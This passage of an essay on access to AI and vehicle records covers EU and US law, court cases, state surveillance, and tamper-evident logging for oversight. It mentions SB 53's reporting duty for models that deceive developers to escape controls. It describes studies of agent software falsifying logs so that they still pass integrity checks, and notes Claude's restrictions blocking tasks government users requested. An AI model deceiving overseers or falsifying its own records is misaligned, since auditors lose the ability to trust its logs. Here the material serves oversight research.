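The Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, and fine a company that defies certain orders up to 5% of its average daily income for each day of delay. A preservation order is especially useful because the Office can issue it before anyone knows what the records show and before a 30-day deletion rule erases them, though it can't recover conversations the company never stored.

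The AI Office may use what it collects through these powers only to enforce the AI Act. That should stop it from passing a chatbot's logs to tax inspectors, for example, though another authority might have its own power to ask for them.

### California and the US government

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

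The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model, tampering with one, or loss of control over one, but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if no one is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

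The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not count. Nor would the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, because it had fewer victims than the threshold and the law requires the model itself to contribute to the harm in specified ways.

California's SB 53 gives the state no general right to read logs and sets no retention period for them. Developers that black out parts of their published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years, but those documents describe policies and tests. The law therefore does much more to make companies disclose disasters than to let anyone check their accounts. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly see the state's anonymised annual summaries.

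The EU's logging rules focus on ordinary decisions, such as who gets a loan, while California's focus on rare catastrophes. Neither set of rules would usually apply to an agent that emails the wrong spreadsheet.

The US has no federal law that gives regulators general access to AI logs. Federal duties apply to particular industries. For example, a federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

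### Users and owners

Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, people and businesses that own, rent or lease a connected product, such as a car, tractor or robot vacuum cleaner, have a right to the data it generates. The company must supply the data on request, free of charge and in a format a computer can read. It must supply the data continuously where that is relevant and technically feasible. Users can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent mechanic or an expert investigating a crash.

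The right covers raw readings and data the company has cleaned up enough to be usable, but not conclusions its software has drawn from them through substantial further work. A car's owner should be able to get the speed and pedal positions, but probably not the software's judgement that a shape ahead was a pedestrian, which makes it harder to find out why the car acted as it did than what it did.

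In the Benavides case in Florida, Tesla's snapshot of the crash contained both kinds of information. If the crash had happened in Europe, the driver, who owned the car, could have requested the basic readings under the Data Act, but the family of the woman killed could not, because they were not users of the car. A robotaxi passenger probably isn't a user either, since the passenger buys a ride rather than renting the vehicle.

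Companies can protect trade secrets in three ways, which become progressively harder to justify:

1. They can require the user to agree to confidentiality measures before they release the data.
2. They can withhold or stop supplying the data if the user refuses or breaks the agreement.
3. They can refuse a particular request outright if they show that serious economic damage is highly likely even with those measures.

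A company that withholds data has to explain why in writing and notify the regulator, and the user can challenge the decision. This is better than letting a company simply label a field "confidential", although a driver with one damaged car may decide that a challenge isn't worth the effort. A company can also restrict access if releasing the data could undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people.

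The Data Act covers only data that the company has or can easily obtain, and it doesn't set a minimum retention period. Sellers must tell buyers before the sale what data the product generates and how long they intend to store it. Few people choose a car by how long its crash data is kept, though some buyers might use this information to do so.

Chatbots mostly fall outside the Data Act, but their users can rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles anyone to a copy of their personal data on request, normally within a month. That right also covers bystanders, such as a pedestrian recorded on a robotaxi's video. It covers only the requester's own data, so it is a poor way to learn whether the system treats other people differently.

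### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

Courts can demand much more than any of these laws, as they did in a copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for allegedly using the newspaper's articles to train its models without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversations to see how often it reproduced their work. They worried that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

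On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers' requests, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so millions of people who deleted chats that summer wrongly expected them to be erased.

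One user tried to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang refused. OpenAI also objected on its users' behalf, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, with exceptions for some accounts, and OpenAI kept what it had already saved.

The next dispute was about who could read the logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. After the publishers accepted, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that at least 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

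In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She accepted that conversations that did not copy an article could still matter, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people used ChatGPT. If the publishers saw only the conversations that copied articles, they could not work out how common copying was. A crash investigator may need recordings of uneventful trips for the same reason.

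OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, so the sample was at most 0.2% of them. Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. He agreed that the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the data gave users enough protection. He also distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT's users had submitted their words voluntarily.

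The safeguards protect users only partly. Software can remove a name or phone number, but a person who describes a rare illness, an employer and a divorce in one conversation may still be recognisable. The publishers also never had to show that any particular user had done anything wrong, because the main tests in a civil case are whether the evidence is relevant and the request proportionate.

The case shows how much outsiders can obtain when they have money, a lawsuit and a judge willing to overrule the operator. Most people harmed by an AI system have none of these when the record is due for deletion. Courts also usually rely on the company to search its own files, which failed badly in the Benavides case.

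### Police and the Chatrie ruling

A man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019. Witnesses and security video suggested he had been using a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find phones that had been near the building.

Google first gave police an hour of anonymous location data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of a robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside that radius. Police then chose three and got their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

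On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining a phone's location history from a company was a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police will therefore normally need a valid warrant to demand this data, though they can still act without one in an emergency.

The government had argued that two hours of data revealed too little to matter. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that police could pick those two hours from a record of everywhere the person had been. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, an officer might ask for one morning and then for the same afternoon.

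The government's other argument relied on the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court had applied it to bank records and dialled phone numbers in the 1970s. Kagan refused to apply it here, because people who use ordinary phone services are not choosing to share a detailed record of their movements. Google had repeatedly prompted users to switch on Location History and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

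### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid and sent that question back to a lower court. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because police, not a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. Police first asked for the extra data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Some of the data they received showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

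Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence from a flawed warrant if police relied on it in good faith. The justices left that issue to the lower court too. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that he will lose on it, and adds that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

Justice Alito argued in dissent that the Court had issued advice that would not affect the case, about a method that no longer worked. Police sent Google more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but in July 2025 the company moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google's storage decision closed off this investigative method before the Court ruled on it.

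On the main question, Alito thought that Chatrie had accepted the risk of disclosure by choosing an optional service. The data covered two hours around a public place, whereas the Court's previous ruling on phone locations, in 2018, concerned at least seven days. He also asked why location data should have protection that bank records lack, when a card statement can also reveal a visit to a clinic. This is a good objection that the majority did not really answer, but it could also be a reason to protect bank records better.

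### Chatbot conversations and vehicle data

The ruling is about location data, but Kagan compared that data with emails, documents, photos and calendars, which people see as their own even when a company stores them. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects litigation over whether the warrant requirement covers other cloud records. A conversation with a chatbot is usually more like an email than a dialled number, so courts will probably require a warrant for a named person's chats. OpenAI's policy already requires one. But Alito wrote that Google searches still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", and a prosecutor could argue that a question to a chatbot is just a longer search.

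A request to search everyone's conversations would be harder to judge. Suppose someone is poisoned and police ask an AI company for every user who asked about that poison in the previous month. The list could include the poisoner, but also nurses, novelists and worried parents. State courts have disagreed about similar requests for search terms. Paul, Weiss cites a 2023 Colorado decision that required a warrant and a 2025 Pennsylvania decision that did not.

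Vehicle data is less certain still, because a car on a public road is in plain view. The Court ruled in 1983 that police could follow a car with a simple radio beeper without conducting a search, and in *Chatrie* it distinguished that case instead of overturning it. But it also repeated that people don't expect the police to record every movement of their cars. How courts apply this will probably depend on the source of the data:

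- A car's own GPS history can show months of trips to private addresses, so it has a strong claim to protection.
- A robotaxi customer's trip history is similar, and most customers create it by using a phone app.
- A robotaxi's street video shows people in public, so a request for a few minutes of it has a weaker claim.
- Plate readers also watch public roads, but a large network can reconstruct the same travel history as GPS. Police agencies often hold these scans themselves, so they may have no company to send a warrant to.

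State laws on plate readers will therefore still matter a great deal. The ruling also concerns data that police demand, so it does not settle whether they can buy similar data, and does not stop a company from reporting a user on its own initiative, as OpenAI considered doing before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The table sets out the main routes as they stood in late 2026.

| Who asks | Legal basis | Records within reach | Main gap |
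|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator in the EU | AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Not in force until December 2027 or August 2028; unchanged older systems are mostly exempt |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 75a | Records of AI systems under its supervision | Cannot recover what a company never stored |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | No general access to logs; most incidents are too small |
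| US road safety regulator | Federal crash-reporting order | Reports of crashes involving automated driving | Companies report only the crashes they hear about |
| Owner or renter of a connected product | EU Data Act | The product's sensor readings | Leaves out the software's conclusions and gives bystanders no rights |
| Person in the record | EU data protection law | That person's own data | Reveals little about how the system treats others |
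| Party to a US lawsuit | Court orders to preserve and produce evidence | Anything relevant and proportionate, including millions of chats | Needs a lawsuit, often after records have gone |
| US police | Fourth Amendment warrant | Phone location history, and probably a named user's chats | Unsettled for plate scans, street video and searches of everyone's chats |

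## Do the records concentrate power?

Power concentration means a lasting shift of control over people, markets or institutions to a few firms, officials or states. Governments and large companies hold most of the records discussed so far, but they were powerful before they had this data. The records concentrate power only if they give their holders control they would otherwise lack. This is hard to establish because powerful organisations are also the best placed to collect data.

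### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags some of them for investigation. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the mobile app that connects officials to the platform and examined what data it requested and what instructions it gave officers.

The platform collects data from security cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, and checkpoints that log identity cards and number plates. It also uses official records, such as those on car ownership. Officials collect much of the rest by visiting homes, questioning people and typing the answers into the app.

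The flagging seems to rely largely on simple rules. If someone drives a car registered to another person, for example, the system sends an officer to find out why. Unusually high or low electricity use or a phone that drops off the network can also prompt a visit. Officers receive their tasks and report back through the app, which also scores their performance.

A leaked government bulletin, published by a consortium of journalists in 2019, reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps for "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the camps held up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

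The government controlled Xinjiang before it had the records. It already had the police and the courts, and it could collect the data only because residents could not refuse a checkpoint or a home visit. It also hired tens of thousands of extra police, so the system did not replace human labour in the way that some theories of an AI-assisted takeover predict.

But the records probably extended the government's reach. Without them, police could still have detained people at random, but they would have struggled to notice that one farmer had borrowed a neighbour's car. Nobody knows how many of the 15,683 detainees would otherwise have stayed free.

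### What American agencies buy

Many federal agencies avoid the warrant requirement for location history by buying similar data from brokers. Their theory is that the requirement covers only records a company is forced to produce. Much of the data comes from phone apps and online advertising, but cars can also supply this market, as General Motors showed by selling driving data.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes the US military's purchases of commercial data. Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes the contents of messages. The Pentagon admits that it buys such data but has not revealed how much.

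*Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had to disclose 341 searches in Webloc, a tool that gets phone locations from advertising systems. Of these, 222 were linked to active case numbers, 64 to violent crime and 55 to training or demonstrations. In an arson case, the prosecutor and the judge were so uneasy about the data that investigators got a court order for phone tower records. The ATF cancelled the contract in June 2026, six days after congressional staff briefed its director on the legal problems.

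The arson case suggests that investigators sometimes buy data when they could have gone to a judge. So the purchase did little to help them solve that crime, but it let them search without anyone's permission, which shifts power from courts to agencies.

That shift could last. FBI director Kash Patel told senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data and that the data has produced "valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) took this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, but FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the bureau disputed that reading. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill is pending.

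### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Agencies that have bought the data still need a way to read it, and that need was part of a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.

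Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can turn those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that military decisions belong to the government.

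Before Amodei published the statement, the Pentagon's spokesman had written that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a veto. The spokesman wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" for its operational decisions, as quoted in ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). The concern had some basis, since Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

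The two sides defined "surveillance" differently. Just Security notes that the Pentagon does not count buying commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. Under that definition, the Pentagon could obey every law against surveillance and still do what Amodei feared. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule this out either.

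In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government planned to appeal. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not punish the company by telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

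On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

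The Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic's refusal. In May, it announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for lawful use of their AI on its classified networks. The refusal would have mattered more if Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, but Anthropic would then have had alarming influence over the armed forces. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, argues that people's privacy should not depend on contract talks between a company and the military.

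### The cost of reading a city's records

During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. An AI model could now do much of the reading. The following estimate gives the rough cost of processing one person's location and messages for a year.

It makes these assumptions:

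- The person's phone records its location every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. Each reading takes up 25 tokens.
- The person sends and receives 100 text messages a day. Each takes up 30 tokens, including the time and the other person's name.
- The model reads one day at a time, with 500 tokens of instructions, and writes a 200-token summary. At the end of the year it reads all the summaries and writes a 3,000-token profile.
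- The model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes. Anthropic charged this for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, when it launched in October 2025, and the estimate assumes that a suitable model costs about the same now.
- The city has a million people with the same amount of data each.
- The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the records, paying staff and checking the results.

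| Task | Tokens | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Read the locations | 2.63 million | $2.63 |
| Read the messages | 1.10 million | $1.10 |
| Read the daily instructions | 183,000 | $0.18 |
| Write the daily summaries, then reread them | 73,000 each way | $0.44 |
| Write the final profile | 3,000 | $0.02 |
| **Total for one person** | | **About $4.40** |
| **Total for a city of one million** | | **About $4.4 million** |

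A model with prices five times as high would cost about $22 per person, and one at a tenth of the price would cost 44 cents. Ordinary software could also reduce the location readings to a list of stops. With ten stops a day at 30 tokens each, the total would fall to about $1.80 per person.

Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 55 hours to read one person's messages. Reading the whole city's would take more than 27,000 full-time readers. A model could process a year of records for the 100,000 people in the Army's files for about $440,000, or $4.40 per person.

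A city government could therefore afford the reading, and cost will do little to stop a national one. The law still limits this, because police generally need a warrant for the contents of messages, and brokers mostly sell other kinds of data. Errors are also an obstacle. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the city, police would have 10,000 false suspects, and investigating them would cost far more than the reading did. But a government willing to detain innocent people, as China's was in Xinjiang, has less reason to care about false positives.

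AI can also make bought data more revealing. Older software usually linked two datasets through something they shared, such as a phone number. Just Security cites studies in which language models used people's writing to match anonymous accounts to named profiles and to infer political views the writers had not stated. An analyst could ask such a model who in a city was likely to join a protest, even if nobody had recorded that information.

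### Do companies gain a lasting lead?

A company can gain power over a market if its records improve its product, the better product attracts more users, and those users generate more records. The company is more likely to keep its lead if the extra data is very useful and rivals cannot easily do without it.

Web search is a good test case because search engines have kept logs for decades. In 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined and that this volume helped it improve its results. In 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google had also paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, so the records helped it keep its lead but were not the only cause.

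Old records seem to matter less than recent ones. In 2017, the economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker reported little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines shortened the time they kept their logs. This finding supports calls for companies to delete data sooner, although it may not apply to AI.

AI companies clearly value records of users' conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking ordinary users to let it train on their chats and keep them for up to five years. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, so a lot of their most valuable usage gives them no training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with few users at the time, released a model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so,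 a rival can get some of the benefit of a leading company's data without seeing its logs.

Driverless cars should offer a better case for a data advantage, because dangerous situations are rare. If a hazard appears once every 10 million miles, a million cars each driving 30 miles a day would meet it three times a day on average. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis each driving 150 miles a day would meet it about once every three weeks.

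Tesla had far more camera-equipped cars on the road than Waymo, yet Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, almost five years before Tesla launched its first robotaxis, which carried safety monitors. Waymo's cars have more kinds of sensors than Tesla's, and the company used detailed maps and a great deal of simulation. Cruise also had years of recordings from driverless cars, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. More data would not have helped Cruise recover the trust it lost by giving an incomplete account of a crash.

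Usage data probably helps leading companies stay ahead, but money, computing power and good engineering seem to matter more. The advantage may last longer when customers can't move their records to a competitor. Someone who has used one assistant for years may stay because it has records of their projects, even if a competitor's model is better.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Cloud companies have a different kind of power, because they store other organisations' records and can cut off the service. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The military's own servers reportedly could not store so many calls.

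Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the reports, it began another review. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had looked at its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not opened the customer's files. These records supported parts of the reporting, including that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

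Microsoft could therefore see roughly how much storage and AI a customer used, and where, but by its own account it did not look at what the customer had stored. Journalists with inside sources had to explain what the storage was for. Microsoft could then switch off the services without a court order.

Microsoft's power had limits, though. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first articles, possibly to another cloud company. Microsoft also continued its other work for the Israeli military. As with the Pentagon, a customer with money and other suppliers could replace the company that refused. A small human rights group would find it much harder to move thousands of terabytes in a week.

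The records extended Israel's existing power over the Palestinian territories, as they did China's in Xinjiang. Israel controlled the territories long before the cloud contract, but cloud storage reportedly let the unit go from recording selected suspects to keeping the calls of a much larger population, and search them later for people who had not been suspects when the calls were recorded.

### Cars as a foreign threat

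Governments already treat foreign custody of car data as a strategic risk. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against certain connected-car technology from companies tied to China or Russia. The rule covers the equipment that links a car to outside networks and the software that drives the car. The department feared that a hostile government could collect sensitive data through the cars or interfere with them remotely.

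In 2021, China's military banned Teslas from some of its sites because of their cameras, and in October new Chinese rules restricted the export of many kinds of car data.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Bans covered software from model year 2027 and connection hardware from model year 2030 if the supplier is tied to China or Russia | Keeps "important" car data in the country unless it passes a security review |
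| Examples of what it covers | Mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi links; automated driving software | Traffic near military sites; street video showing faces or plates; personal data on more than 100,000 people |
| Effect on foreign carmakers | Bars Chinese-controlled companies from selling new connected cars, even if they build them in the US | Lets them sell cars if they store the data locally, as Tesla does |

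Techdirt describes a 2026 bill that would stop Chinese cars from even visiting the US. Senator Elissa Slotkin called such a car a "traveling surveillance package" that sends its data to Beijing. Techdirt considers the bill performative and suspects it is meant to protect American carmakers from cheaper competitors. Fear of spying and protectionism may both be motives, and a ban is poor evidence that anyone has used the cars to spy.

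Both the Chinese and American governments are willing to hold such data themselves. China has required electric cars, including those from foreign brands, to send location and other readings to government-backed monitoring centres. In 2024, Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries, but it has not stopped them from selling similar data to American agencies.

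### Records that constrain the powerful

Records can also weaken the organisations that hold them. Access logs from Flock's plate readers helped expose police officers who had tracked former partners. Human Rights Watch could describe how the Xinjiang platform worked because it obtained the app, and the leaked bulletin contained figures that the Chinese government would not have published. Microsoft confirmed parts of the reporting about Unit 8200 using its own records.

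Exposure works best when someone can act on it. Members of Congress could question the ATF's director in public, and the agency gave up its phone-tracking tool. Xinjiang had no independent court or legislature that could question the police in this way.

Outsiders also rarely have the records they need. US intelligence agencies published their first report on purchases of commercial data in September 2026. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

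AI also makes it cheaper for watchdogs to read logs. At 50 tokens each, the 12 million plate searches EFF collected would come to about 600 million tokens, which a model could read for around $600 at the prices above. A newspaper could afford that, but unlike the police, it would first have to get the logs.

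## Can the records serve oversight without enabling surveillance?

A newspaper that obtains an access log has to trust that nobody edited it first, and entries in some of Flock's public logs changed between downloads. Engineers have a good remedy for this problem. Other designs let outsiders learn from records without reading them, or prevent any one organisation from opening them alone.

### Logs that expose later changes

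A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

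h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the new fingerprint. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and entry 500 records a police officer's search. If someone later changes the officer's name, h(500) changes, which changes h(501), and so on up to h(1000). An auditor who kept the original h(1000) can recompute the chain and find that the final fingerprint no longer matches.

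Checking one entry this way means recomputing everything after it. A Merkle tree is much quicker. The computer hashes every entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then pairs up the results, until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. With four entries, the calculation is:

- L1 = H(e1), L2 = H(e2), L3 = H(e3), L4 = H(e4)
- A = H(L1, L2) and B = H(L3, L4)
- Root = H(A, B)

To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor e3, L4 and A. Without seeing any other entries, the auditor computes L3 from e3, B from L3 and L4, and the root from A and B. If the result matches the root the auditor already has, the log contains e3 exactly as the operator first recorded it.

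A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 rounds of pairing, so the proof contains 20 fingerprints. The first stands for one neighbouring entry, the second for two, the third for four and the twentieth for 524,288. Together they stand for the other 1,048,575 entries but take up 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted the tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million entries, their proof took up 3 kilobytes, where a simple hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

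### Why someone else must hold the root

An operator that controls the whole log can change entry 500, recompute every later fingerprint and present a consistent new chain. Outsiders can detect the change only if one of them has kept a fingerprint of the original log. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta with originating hash chains for timestamping. In 1995 their company, Surety, began addressing this problem by printing a fingerprint of its records in the New York Times every week, which put copies beyond its control.

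Today an operator can send its roots to a regulator, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a blockchain version for AI agents, mostly on simulated activity. A hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later fingerprint depended on it. Adding a Merkle tree fixed this, but only the outside copy of the root exposed an operator that kept two versions of its history, one for each side of a dispute. Publishing a root after every 100 entries would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries at the fees they assumed, so cost is not a good reason to avoid it. Entries made since the last published root remain unprotected.

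If Tesla had filed a cryptographic fingerprint of each crash snapshot with an outside party when the snapshot arrived, the plaintiffs in the Benavides case could have shown that a snapshot existed when the company told the court it had no more data.

Unlike a root, a proof can reveal useful information about the log's contents. The proof for e3 includes L4, the fingerprint of somebody else's entry. If that entry is just a number plate, the auditor can hash every possible plate until one matches. California's standard format allows about 176 million combinations, which a modern graphics card can try in under a second. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

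A log that contains people's movements is still dangerous, because making a record hard to alter does not limit who reads it and can make deletion difficult. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one solution, which is to encrypt the contents and build the chain from cryptographic fingerprints and decisions. The operator can then make old contents unreadable without breaking the chain. An auditor can still check that an agent took an action and whether the rules allowed it, but can no longer read the message the agent sent.

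The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but not this kind of protection. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that technical standards could add it.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the operator's software writes, even if it is false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an AI agent falsify its own log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

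Ordinary software also leaves events out of logs without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the software rejected them, prompted the model for one, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the logs looked complete but lacked requests that the model had made.

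*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing a log cannot show whether entries were left out of it. Suppose a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log cannot confirm the company's claim.

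The auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators do not write. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail server's log shows four. This doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, since a person might have used the same account, but the auditor now knows where to look. The company's claim is easier to disprove than to prove, because one email missing from a complete list of approvals is enough to disprove it, whereas proof requires evidence about every email sent.

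Dai and colleagues tested a second record kept outside the agent's software. They compared it with the agent's own log and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The best AI model that judged the logs without the second record detected only about half the alterations.

The company that supplies the model often has a second record of an agent's conversations, but under zero data retention it keeps none. For cars, the second record may come from a camera on a school bus or a building. Adding independent records therefore tends to increase surveillance. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim. For the emails, the mail server would need to store only the time, the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, not the message.

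### Learning from conversations without reading them

Investigators sometimes need to know how thousands of people use a system and have no interest in any one of them. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
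2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio shows the analyst groups of conversations and their sizes. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. It also found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines, even though none of the conversations broke the rules on its own.

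The third step would remove a single dangerous conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding one example of extreme misuse. Summaries also omit the exact words and the order of events, which an investigator would need to work out, for example, why an agent emailed the wrong file.

Anthropic runs Clio with different settings for its own safety investigations. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small authorised team can trace the results to individual accounts. This makes sense for catching spammers, but it also means Clio's privacy depends on settings that Anthropic controls. A company or government with the same software could use it to sort people by their politics.

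In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design studies using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic (2026) reports that they received only grouped results. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people handing consequential tasks to Claude. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, safety, confidentiality and accuracy, but had no other control over the findings.

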